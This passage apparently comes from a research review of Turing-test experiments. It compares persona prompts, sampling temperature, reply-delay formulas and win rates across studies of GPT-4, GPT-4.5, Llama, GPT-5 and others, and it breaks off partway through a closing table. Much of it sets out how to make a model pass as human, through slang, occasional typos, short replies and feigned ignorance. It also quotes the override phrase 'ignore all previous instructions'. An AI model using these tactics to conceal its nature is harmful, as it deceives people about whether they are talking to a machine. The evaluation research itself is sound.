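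- Using some slang and making occasional spelling and grammar errors. Interrogators didn't expect an AI to write informally, and often gave informality as their reason for a "human" verdict.

- Not knowing too much, especially about languages and maths. Writing in a language other than English was one of the interrogators' most effective strategies in the first version of the study. A stranger who replies in fluent Turkish and then in fluent Korean is probably not a person. The instruction is hard for a model to follow, however. Players of "Human or Not?" found that bots with orders to know only English still understood messages in other languages and answered them sensibly, while claiming not to speak the language.

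- Knowing the rules of the game and the recent news. The prompt lists events from after the end of GPT-4's training, since interrogators liked to ask about the news.

For the later experiment, the software also added a name, a city, the languages spoken there and the time. In the public game, GPT-4 had often got the time wrong because the early prompts gave it in Coordinated Universal Time, and the model made errors when converting it to its character's time zone.

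An earlier prompt, Juliet, tells the model that it is an "unfathomably intelligent, intuitively canny, and ruthlessly machiavellian" AI that must hide its nature at all costs. It lists traits that make people suspicious, such as being formal, friendly, wordy or clever, and calls for frequent typing errors. Much of this advice is the same as Dragon's, but GPT-4 with Juliet had a pass rate of only about 25 per cent in the first version of the study.

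The study can't show why Dragon did better than Juliet, because the two prompts differ in dozens of ways, as do most pairs of prompts in the study. A model may well do better with a character to play than with a list of mistakes to avoid, which would fit how these models continue a text in the style it sets up. But Dragon's advantage could come from its brevity, its bored tone, a few well-chosen words, or all of these together. To find out, somebody would have to remove one instruction at a time and play several hundred games with each version.

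Jones and Bergen's experience suggests that the instructions in a prompt interact. They found that a change which solved one problem often created a new sign that the witness was a machine. Interrogators caught witnesses for being too formal or too informal, and for writing too much or too little. Jones and Bergen conclude that no single style will convince everybody. If so, a prompt's score depends partly on which interrogators judge the witness, and a revision that convinces one interrogator may make another suspicious.

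### Temperature and spelling errors

In a few comparisons, Jones and Bergen changed only one thing. These comparisons are small, but easier to interpret than comparisons between two different characters.

Jones and Bergen used sampling temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The same prompt had a pass rate of 50 per cent at one temperature and 30 per cent at another. That gap is about two-thirds as large as the one between Dragon and the "Human or Not?" prompt, yet a team could easily leave the temperature at its default and never mention it.

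Raising the temperature could plausibly help or hurt. At a low temperature the model may sound generic, and a returning player may recognize a line from an earlier game. At a high temperature it produces more variety but also more strange sentences. A 20-point gap should be relied on only if it comes from a fair number of games. If temperature made no difference, two groups of 50 games would still differ by at least 20 points about one time in 25, and two groups of 20 games about one time in five.

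The prompts also varied in whether they asked for errors in spelling, grammar and capitalization. Some interrogators gave a machine's mistakes as their reason for judging it human, while others identified a machine because its mistakes were unconvincing or too frequent. People make particular kinds of errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out an apostrophe. A model told only to misspell may choose words that people rarely get wrong, or spread its errors too evenly. Asking for occasional errors, as in Dragon, is probably safer than asking for frequent ones, as in Juliet.

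### Different players met different prompts

On a public site that ran prompts in batches, players' experience differed between prompts, which makes the prompts harder to compare. Of Dragon's 855 games, 709 (83 per cent) were the interrogator's first. For an older prompt called November, the figure was 87 of 446 (20 per cent).

In the full version of their study, Jones and Bergen found that people who had played more games were better at detecting machines. They had found no sign of learning in the first version, but about half of those participants had played only once and few had played more than three times. Some of the difference in the full study may be because good players enjoy the game and keep playing. Learning is also a natural explanation, since the site told players after every game whether they had been right.

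As a made-up example, suppose two prompts each fool 52 per cent of beginners and 40 per cent of experienced players. Either prompt would have a pass rate of 50 per cent with Dragon's mix of players and 42 per cent with November's. The eight-point difference would come entirely from the players.

The real effect may be smaller for good prompts. In the first version of the study, November had a pass rate of 41 per cent in first games and 40 per cent overall, and the best prompt of that time had 40 per cent in first games and 41 per cent overall. The prompts that did better against beginners were mostly the weaker GPT-4 ones. Even so, Dragon's lead of a few points over its nearest rivals means little. The gaps between 6 and 50 per cent and between 21 and 50 per cent are much too large for this effect to explain.

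The basic version of the sampling rule that Russo and colleagues describe assumes that each option has a fixed success rate. If players gradually learn to recognize a character, its true success rate falls, but the software keeps choosing it for too long because its old wins still count.

Jones and Bergen recruited players through social media. In the first version of the study, the players were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties with postgraduate degrees and an interest in language models. Players had no financial incentive to try hard. Some human witnesses pretended to be bots, which also makes the remaining gap between Dragon and real people look smaller than it should. When only one person was online, the site could only match that person with machines, and players began to suspect this. For the first version, Jones and Bergen removed 389 games because the interrogator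 had met a machine in the previous three, but they think some of the bias remained.

For these reasons, 50 per cent is a rough estimate of how well Dragon would do with people who hadn't volunteered for a guessing game. Jones and Bergen's follow-up gave a better estimate by recruiting paid participants, assigning them to witnesses at random and allowing each only one game. With the adapted Dragon prompt, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54 per cent.

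## Preregistered experiments with and without a persona prompt

After the public games, Jones and Bergen ran controlled experiments that were preregistered, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The first, in 2024, tested GPT-4 with the adapted Dragon prompt. A larger study then tested two models, each with a persona prompt in some games and a minimal prompt in others, so it shows how much the persona affects the results.

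### GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment

For the first experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person for up to five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent, with about 100 games for each.

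Jones and Bergen tried to remove clues unrelated to the conversation itself. A machine is available immediately, while a human partner takes time to arrive, so interrogators assigned to a machine waited for the average time that recent human pairs had waited. The "typing" animation appeared after two to five seconds for both human and machine witnesses. The software chose the machine's home city partly by whether people there were likely to be free at that hour.

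The Dragon prompt had scored 49.7 per cent in public, and its score of 54 per cent here (95 per cent interval 44 to 63) suggests the first result wasn't a fluke of the website. But the paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, is too strong. Interrogators judged real people to be human 13 percentage points more often than GPT-4, so an interrogator who met equal numbers of both would be right in about 56 or 57 per cent of games.

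GPT-3.5's score was a surprise, because Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat it. Both models had the same prompt, and the four-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. With only 100 games per model, the experiment would usually have failed to detect even a true gap of ten points.

Under the adapted prompt, the model may use the slang words "bet" and "fr" very occasionally, but not "mate" or "innit". It should keep most messages under 30 characters and guess if the interrogator asks about the weather. It should also avoid overdoing the slang and misspellings at the start, because the interrogator is a stranger. Even with these rules, when interrogators identified GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as an AI, their most common reasons were that it seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality.

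### Choosing the systems for the three-party test

For their larger study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) switched to the three-party format. They note that in earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

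They first ran an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. One persona prompt and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-405B, did best. They then fixed these systems and tested them on 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21). After analysing those games, they repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39).

There were six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with both prompts, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only with the minimal one. ELIZA was there to check that interrogators could detect an obvious machine.

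Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. As interrogators, they met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, Llama with the persona prompt, one of these two models with the minimal prompt, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA, in a random order. They therefore couldn't learn to recognize a witness by meeting it repeatedly, as returning players could on the public site. However, they met the same persona twice, once from each model. They received no feedback after a round.

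The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters and games to five minutes, but the interrogator could stop sooner. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

### What the two prompts contained

Besides stating the goal of passing as human, the minimal prompt, which Jones and Bergen call "no-persona", contains a lot of information:

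- the rules of the game, as the human participants read them
- a description of the interface that the human players see
- news from after the end of the model's training
- facts that participants in that population would share, such as the current psychology courses for the students or the payment for the Prolific workers

The persona prompt includes the same kinds of information and adds the introverted 19-year-old, who also knows internet culture and uses slang.

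The minimal prompt therefore briefs the witness on the rules and recent news, and the witness could probably tell a student which classes are running this term. A model with no prompt would lack this information, and Jones and Bergen expect it would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. The minimal-prompt scores shouldn't be quoted as the scores of an unprompted model.

Both prompts supplied recent news, which makes the comparison a fairly strict test of the persona. If only the persona prompt had included the news, any advantage might have come from knowing who won an election. As it is, the difference in their results has to come from the instructions about whom to imitate and how to write.

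### How long the machine waits before replying

Jones and Bergen give the exact formula for the machine's reply delay in their 2024 paper. For a reply of *n* characters to a message of *m* characters, the delay in seconds is

1 + *a* × *n* + *b* × *m* + *g*.

The software draws *a*, *b* and *g* at random for each reply. Typing speed, *a*, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.03. Reading speed, *b*, has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.003. Simulated thinking time, *g*, comes from a gamma distribution with parameters 2.5 and 0.25, so it is usually under a second but sometimes longer.

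At 0.3 seconds per character, the machine appears to type about 40 words a minute, an ordinary speed for a person. A polite reply of 150 characters to a 40-character question takes about 48 seconds, so at most six would fit in a five-minute game.

The persona prompt makes the model's replies shorter, so the delay formula gives them shorter delays and more of them fit into each game. Part of the persona's advantage could come from this faster pace. Testing a third prompt that asked only for short replies would show how much.

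### Results with students and Prolific workers

The table gives the number of games that each machine won, meaning that the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| Llama, persona prompt | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
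| Llama, minimal prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

Jones and Bergen report overall win rates of 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. The counts are safer to use than the paper's test statistics. For Llama's 49 wins among the undergraduates, the paper gives a *z* value (the distance from chance in standard errors) of −0.961 in one place and −0.193 in another. Recalculating *z* from the counts gives −0.96. The −0.193 is probably a copying mistake, because it matches the size of the standard error.

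The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent, a gain of 37 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 28 to 47, calculated from the counts). Llama's win rate rose from 38 to 56 per cent, a gain of 18 points (interval about 7 to 29). Both models gained in both populations. The software matched interrogators with witnesses at random, and the model and format stayed the same, so the extra instructions must have caused most of the difference.

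The choice of prompt also changes how the models compare. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama do about equally well, with Llama slightly ahead. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 leads by about 17 points. A team that used only the minimal prompt would have concluded that the choice of model didn't matter.

It might also have concluded that GPT-4.5 was no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt in either population, but each comparison involved fewer than 150 games. With the two populations combined, GPT-4.5 leads by 12 points, with an interval from about 1 to 23, so it probably was somewhat better.

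Every machine did 6 to 21 points worse against the students than against the Prolific workers. Llama with the persona prompt lost most of its games with students but won almost two-thirds of those with Prolific workers, so its overall win rate of 56 per cent would change with the mix of participants.

A team that tested only the Prolific workers might have reported that no persona was needed, because neither model scored significantly below chance with the minimal prompt in that population. With only about 70 games per model, though, a model can score somewhat below chance without the difference being significant. The students, judging the same two models with the same prompt, picked the human almost three times out of four.

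Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human partners and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The students also asked more questions about logic and maths, while Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference in questions doesn't explain much of the gap, since students were more accurate than Prolific workers with all but one strategy.

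The persona's age may have mattered too. The 19-year-old persona was compared with real people of about that age in the first experiment and with people twice as old in the second. Students are presumably better judges of how a 19-year-old writes. But they also did better against witnesses without a persona, so the persona's age can explain only part of the difference.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of games, almost three times as often as they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and some people match that idea better than others. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. This would be easy to test. If coached people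 won half of their games against GPT-4.5, most of its lead would have come from good advice about what interrogators expect.

### Why GPT-4o's 21 per cent says little about GPT-4o

GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent and GPT-4o 21, but the two witnesses differed in prompt as well as model, so the 52-point gap can't be attributed to the model alone. The only fair comparison in the study uses the minimal prompt for both, and there GPT-4.5 leads by 14 points.

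UC San Diego states in its announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that each language model had a persona prompt, but GPT-4o did not have one. Someone who relies on the announcement would think that GPT-4o had the same help as GPT-4.5 and still did no better than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen did give GPT-4o a persona in a different experiment, the version of their two-party study published in 2025. They used the same prompt as with GPT-4, and undergraduates judged GPT-4o to be human 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real people. The gap between that 77 per cent and GPT-4o's 21 per cent in the three-party test doesn't measure the effect of the prompt, because the formats were different. Still, a model that can match real people in a two-party test would probably win far more than a fifth of its three-party games if it had a good persona. The 21 per cent is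 a baseline for a widely used model given only a factual briefing, and it doesn't indicate how well GPT-4o could have done.

### GPT-5 in fifteen-minute games

A persona that convinces interrogators for five minutes might fail in a longer conversation, so Jones and Bergen preregistered another experiment with a 15-minute limit and no option to stop early. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games. Each interrogator held two conversations at once, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

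| Machine witness | Wins in 15-minute games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona prompt | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Llama, persona prompt | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 (17%) |

GPT-5's interval runs from about 51 to 67 per cent, so interrogators may have judged it human slightly more often than they did real people. They certainly weren't good at detecting it, even with three times as long to look for mistakes.

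This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at the game than GPT-4.5, which won 76 per cent of its games with Prolific workers, because the time limit changed along with the model. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the prompt in an exploratory study where GPT-4.5 was one of the best performers, and it may not suit GPT-5 as well.

Llama is the only language model that played at both lengths. Its win rate with Prolific workers was 65 per cent in the short games and 56 per cent in the long ones. Longer talks may well have helped the interrogators a little, but with this many games a nine-point drop could also be chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were more accurate about Llama when the conversation lasted longer and less accurate about ELIZA. They could stop whenever they liked, so the ELIZA result may only mean that people who recognized it at once stopped early.

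None of the witnesses in the 15-minute games had the minimal prompt, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 still needed a persona or had become better at working out for itself how a stranger would write. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the effect of a persona may be larger or smaller for later models.

### Which questions and reasons went with correct verdicts

Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions into types, and one game could include several. In the five-minute games, 61 per cent included small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and 50 per cent included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games. Only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge and reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing imagined.

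The interrogators who were right most often hit random keys, wrote nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried this. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind, so they can easily answer such questions.

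In 2024, Jones and Bergen found nearly the opposite for questions about human experiences. Interrogators who asked such questions were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who asked about logic and maths. The newer models may give better answers, but the two studies also used different formats and mixtures of witnesses, so it isn't clear that the questions themselves became less useful.

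These figures don't show whether a strategy works, because interrogators chose their own questions. People who think of typing nonsense may be more skilful in other ways. They may also type nonsense because a strange answer has already made them suspicious. This is probably why interrogators in the 2024 study who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80 per cent of the time. To find out whether a question works, an experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen interrogators to use it.

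Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts are more useful to somebody writing a prompt. In the five-minute three-party games, 27 per cent of the reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, and 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation. But interrogators were most accurate when their reasons concerned how the witness handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or what the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly chose as the human a witness who did not know something that "any AI should know". Typos and lower-case letters are easy to request in a prompt, but it is probably harder to make a model appear ignorant of the right things throughout a conversation.

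Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict players' accuracy across the two populations. Jones and Bergen had wrongly predicted in 2024 that people who knew more about language models would be better at identifying them.

### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment measures the effect of the persona as a whole. It can't show whether the age, the slang or the very short answers contributed most, and Jones and Bergen call for more rigorous research on which features matter. The preregistered games included no other persona, and a different one might have done just as well or better, so the data don't support PsyPost's claim that the models' success depended entirely on this specific persona prompt.

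The best of five prompts is probably not the best possible prompt, given how much the later batches in the public games improved on the early ones. Jones and Bergen also did no fine-tuning in this study, so GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is a lower bound on what the model could have achieved with these interrogators. They have published the transcripts, which others can use to train a better witness.

Since 2023, Jones and Bergen had been writing and testing prompts meant to make models pass as human, with thousands of public games to learn from. In the university's announcement, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans", which is true for someone who already has the prompt. A team that started from nothing might take much longer to find one that works.

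In the same UC San Diego announcement, Bergen says he thinks the models have the ability to appear human but perhaps less ability to figure out what it would take. The gap between GPT-4.5's win rates of 36 per cent with the minimal prompt and 73 per cent with the persona prompt fits this, since the minimal prompt stated the goal and left the method to the model. Alternatively, GPT-4.5 may have been able to work out that it should write like a bored teenager, but kept to the habits of an assistant because nobody had told it to drop them. To help decide between the two explanations, an experimenter could ask GPT-4.5 to write its own persona prompt before the games, without showing it any transcripts or other prompts, and then have it play with the result. A win rate of about 73 per cent would mean that it could work out what to do and needed only to be asked, while a rate near 36 per cent would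 suggest that Bergen is right.

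## Experiments with longer talks, other languages and other judges

In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the Finnish researchers Segersven and Henttonen ran something close to this experiment with a newer model. They told ChatGPT 5.2 about a planned Turing test, asked it to write a prompt, and then had it take the test with that prompt. Interrogators in Finland, who had no time limit, picked it as the human about as often as they picked the real person. In a New Zealand laboratory, also with no time limit, GPT-4-Turbo fooled one interrogator out of 37. The studies used different models, but they also differed in how the model was prepared and how it was tested, and either of these could explain much of the gap.

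### A model that wrote its own prompt in Finnish

Thirty-six people played the Finnish game remotely in their browsers in May 2026, each as interrogator and human witness at the same time. An interrogator typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. After each question, the interrogator chose who they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. They had to ask at least three questions. A game took between 30 and 100 minutes but contained only about five questions on average.

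The researchers' request to ChatGPT 5.2 for a prompt was one paragraph long. The prompt it wrote describes a Finn aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. The instructions are to seem ordinary, not intelligent or helpful, and to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly validation. Jones and Bergen had learned much of this from thousands of games. ChatGPT 5.2 could therefore work out roughly what a persona needs, although its training data may also have included accounts of earlier Turing tests.

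Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction telling the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. This probably helped, since assistants usually give themselves away by writing too much. Both answers also appeared at the same moment, so the interrogator couldn't use reply speed as a clue. An impostor outside the experiment wouldn't have either advantage. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they don't know how much the length instruction affected the result.

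The researchers had expected the model to fail, and preregistered the prediction that interrogators would do better than chance. Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

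Their final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, where "undecided" means a verdict with the lowest confidence rating. Segersven and Henttonen summarise such verdicts with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

The ratio here is (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and 0 is chance. An undecided verdict counts as half right and half wrong, so 36 undecided verdicts would give 0, just as 18 right and 18 wrong would. When nobody is undecided, the ratio equals twice the accuracy minus one.

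The model passed under the preregistered rule because the ratio did not differ significantly from zero. This rule makes passing easier in a small study. With 33 decided games and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/33), or 0.087. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 percentage points, each way. The interrogators were right in 52 per cent of the decided games, so the interval for their true accuracy runs from about 35 to 69 per cent.

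If the interrogators' true accuracy was 65 per cent, the model would win 35 per cent of games, about as many as GPT-4.5 won with the minimal prompt. A study with 33 decided games would fail to detect that difference from chance more often than not. The Finnish result is therefore good evidence that these interrogators couldn't reliably spot the model, but it can't show that they had no ability to spot it.

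The study had no obvious machine like ELIZA to check whether interrogators were paying attention, but their written reasons suggest that they were. In 23 rounds, an interrogator treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Of those verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. When one interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves, the human recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator judged the model to be the human because its answer had a missing comma and the colloquial word "mee". Bored interrogators guessing at random would be right about as often as wrong, so these interrogators were probably reading closely and relying on a clue that no longer identifies humans.

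### One win in 37 games in New Zealand

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury, each of whom took part in only one game. The interrogator sat in a separate room with a laptop for each witness, practised with a dummy chatbot, and then talked to both witnesses for as long as they liked. The interrogator gave a verdict by putting a note saying "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. The average game lasted about 14 minutes.

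Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Its win rate was therefore 3 per cent, and a 95 per cent interval reaches up to about 14 per cent. (One sentence in the results swaps this figure with the one for the man-woman game, but the abstract and the statistics make clear which is which.)

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 man-woman games so they could apply Turing's own criterion. Interrogators were right in only 16, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo needed to match that rate but managed only 3 per cent, which fails by any standard in use. In a sample of this size, 57 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from 50, so their data can't show which benchmark is better.

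Temtsin and colleagues did only modest preparation of the model. They first asked several commercial chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, and rejected those that admitted to being a bot or avoided giving a gender. They then used a chat of ten questions and answers to check whether a chatbot could keep posing as a human. The GPT-4 family did best, and they chose GPT-4-Turbo because it was cheaper than GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0.75 and wrote one short persona prompt. They don't describe any trial games in which people compared different prompts.

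Parts of this prompt look like mistakes in light of the earlier public games. It makes the witness a student at the university but tells it to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences". It calls for human-style grammatical errors "frequently", although interrogators elsewhere had caught machines for making too many errors. It contains no news, date, local time or facts about the campus. It also tells the model to pause before answering, but a language model can't do this because software controls when its words appear. Unless the software added a delay, the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast. Most of these faults are easy to fix, so under METR's guidelines, evaluators should remove them before drawing conclusions about a model.

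Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the five-minute limits in other studies may explain why models passed. One reason they give is that a chatbot can use up a fixed amount of time with long replies, which leaves the interrogator fewer questions. But their own data offer little support for this. The length of a game didn't significantly predict whether the verdict was correct. Four of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four. This isn't strong evidence against their suggestion either, because there was only one wrong verdict in the games with a computer, too few to show whether duration mattered. Interrogators also decided when to stop, so a game may have run long because it was difficult.

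They also object to personas like Dragon. A young character who knows little and is bad at maths reminds them of Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old, and may make interrogators too forgiving. This is a reasonable concern about what a pass means, but it is no reason to think GPT-4-Turbo would have failed with a better prompt. Testing one prompt on one model also can't support their suggestion that the result might hold for other language models.

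A smaller experiment by Restrepo Echavarría had a similar outcome. ChatGPT-4 played ten three-party games of seven minutes each over WhatsApp, with one prompt, and interrogators identified it in nine. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) objects that one prompt and ten games prove little. If the interrogators had guessed at random, the probability of exactly nine correct verdicts would have been 10/1,024, or 0.98 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass the test.

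The ten games show that people could detect this version of ChatGPT-4, but its true win rate is much less certain, with an interval from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The interrogators said they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human. A better prompt might well have fixed this, since the Dragon prompt included an instruction for GPT-4 not to know too much.

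### What happens after a hundred turns

In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) measured conversation length in turns instead of minutes. They gave their models far more example material than Temtsin and colleagues did. The prompt contained 100 turns of an undergraduate's real chat messages, with instructions to imitate her style.

Wu and colleagues' test also allowed several short messages in a row, which people often send when they chat online, whereas most Turing tests make the two sides alternate. The software waited briefly for the other person to finish and then let the model send several messages of its own, with a delay for typing. If the person wrote something new in the meantime and the model had a new answer ready, the software dropped any old messages it hadn't yet sent.

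Since few volunteers would chat for 110 turns, the model wrote both sides of the first 100. A person then talked to it for ten more. 236 volunteers read pairs of transcripts, one from the model and one from the student, and decided which one was the model's. They couldn't ask any questions. The score works like a win rate in a three-party test.

GPT-4 scored 51.9 per cent after 3 turns, 38.9 after 10 and 13.3 after 110. Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 51.8 to 32.1 and then to 7.1 per cent. The two drops have different causes, although both seem at first to show that a longer examination makes a machine easier to identify.

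Going from 3 to 10 turns gave the judges more text to read, which made the test harder. Going from 10 to 110 turns didn't, because the judges read only the last ten turns in both cases, but it added 100 turns of the model's own writing to the prompt. A model that imitates its prompt can then end up imitating its own small mistakes. For example, in alternating chats, the messages of a third model, Alibaba's Qwen-110B, were on average 4 words longer than the student's in the ten-turn test and 14 words longer in the 110-turn test, and the model began to overuse emojis.

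The second drop therefore comes partly from how the model was prepared. An experimenter might reduce it by showing the model the real examples again every ten turns. The decline might also be slower in a real conversation, where a person writes half the text.

Wu and colleagues also varied how many turns of the student's chats they supplied as examples, while keeping the test conversation at ten turns. GPT-4 scored 33.4 per cent with 10 turns of examples, 37.4 per cent with 50 and 38.9 per cent with 100. Ten times as many examples added about 5.5 points, compared with the 13 points GPT-4 lost when the test conversation grew from 3 turns to 10. A different set of instructions might have helped more than extra examples did.

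The effect of bursts is unclear. In ten-turn chats, Claude scored 40 per cent with bursts and 19 per cent with alternating messages, while GPT-4 did slightly worse with bursts. The two formats covered different topics, 15 for bursts and 10 for alternating messages, so a few easy or difficult topics could explain some of these differences.

### Group chats in the Turing Hotel

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 humans and 19 AI agents in chat rooms, four participants to a room. The participants talked for three minutes and then had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans there were.

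This test was brief, and the models were badly prepared for it. All were small open models, and Di Maio and colleagues kept the prompts general so that the same agents could join other communities on their platform. One prompt calls the model an AI assistant and adds "You are lazy". Another describes a 62-year-old librarian who writes in a formal, explanatory style with timelines and references, which is close to the opposite of what works in a Turing test.

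Di Maio and colleagues report that humans had an accuracy of 72 per cent. They say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. Since there are eight ways to label three participants, a random guesser would then be right 12.5 per cent of the time. But in their chart caption, they describe accuracy as the share of individual participants labelled correctly. That would make 72 per cent much less impressive, because a random guesser would score 50 per cent.

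The other reported figures fit the caption better. Half of those the human judges called human really were (a precision of 50 per cent), and they recognised 66 per cent of the humans (the recall). Let *h* be the share of humans among those they judged. They mistook humans for machines in 0.34*h* of cases and, because precision was 50 per cent, machines for humans in 0.66*h*. Their total error is therefore *h* and their accuracy 1 − *h*, the same as that of someone who called everybody a machine.

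The verdicts still contain information. If the three figures come from the same judgments, *h* is about 28 per cent, and people judged about a quarter of the machines and two-thirds of the humans to be human. The machines were probably easy to spot because humans wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the machines wrote more than three times as many and, in most rooms, sent 60 to 95 per cent of the messages.

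### Interrogators who know the subject, or know AI

An interrogator can be an expert on the group the witness claims to belong to. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Listing climbing terms in the persona prompt wouldn't fix this. Jones and Bergen's students may have had a similar advantage when they asked about campus life.

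The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI makes judges more accurate. Wu and colleagues found that judges with experience or knowledge of AI were more accurate, while Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect. Turing wanted jurors who weren't experts on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the computer game. At the Turing Hotel, 13 of the 17 people came from computing, which left too few others for a useful comparison. Experience can also go out of date. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish study, 83 per cent used language models, yet many interrogators thought that a model couldn't write colloquial Finnish.

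The Finnish study doesn't measure the effect of language itself, because nobody played the same game in English with the same model. A fair comparison would need equivalent prompts and interrogators equally familiar with the group the model imitates.

### The two-hour tests in a wager and a forecast

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules set a harder test than any of these experiments. Three judges each interview one machine and three humans, for two hours per interview. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

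The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about general AI whose conditions include a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and expose the machine.

Two hours give judges plenty of time to return to an earlier answer, test a claimed skill or wait for the style to drift. Builders would also have good reason to prepare a machine thoroughly for such a contest, so a failure would be more informative than one with a hastily written prompt. But with only three judges, even a hard test can give an imprecise result. If each judge has an independent probability *p* of calling the machine human, at least two will do so with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is only 30 per cent, this probability is still about 22 per cent, although the ranking rule makes a lucky pass less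 likely.

### Weak preparation or a hard examination?

The table shows how the machine was prepared and tested in each study. The result given for the Turing Hotel is the humans' accuracy. For the other studies, it is either the interrogators' verdicts or how often the machine won.

| Study | Model | Preparation | Duration | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | One short persona prompt in a formal style | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 37 people at a New Zealand university | Machine won 1 of 37 |
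| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | One prompt | 7 minutes | 10 interrogators | Machine won 1 of 10 |
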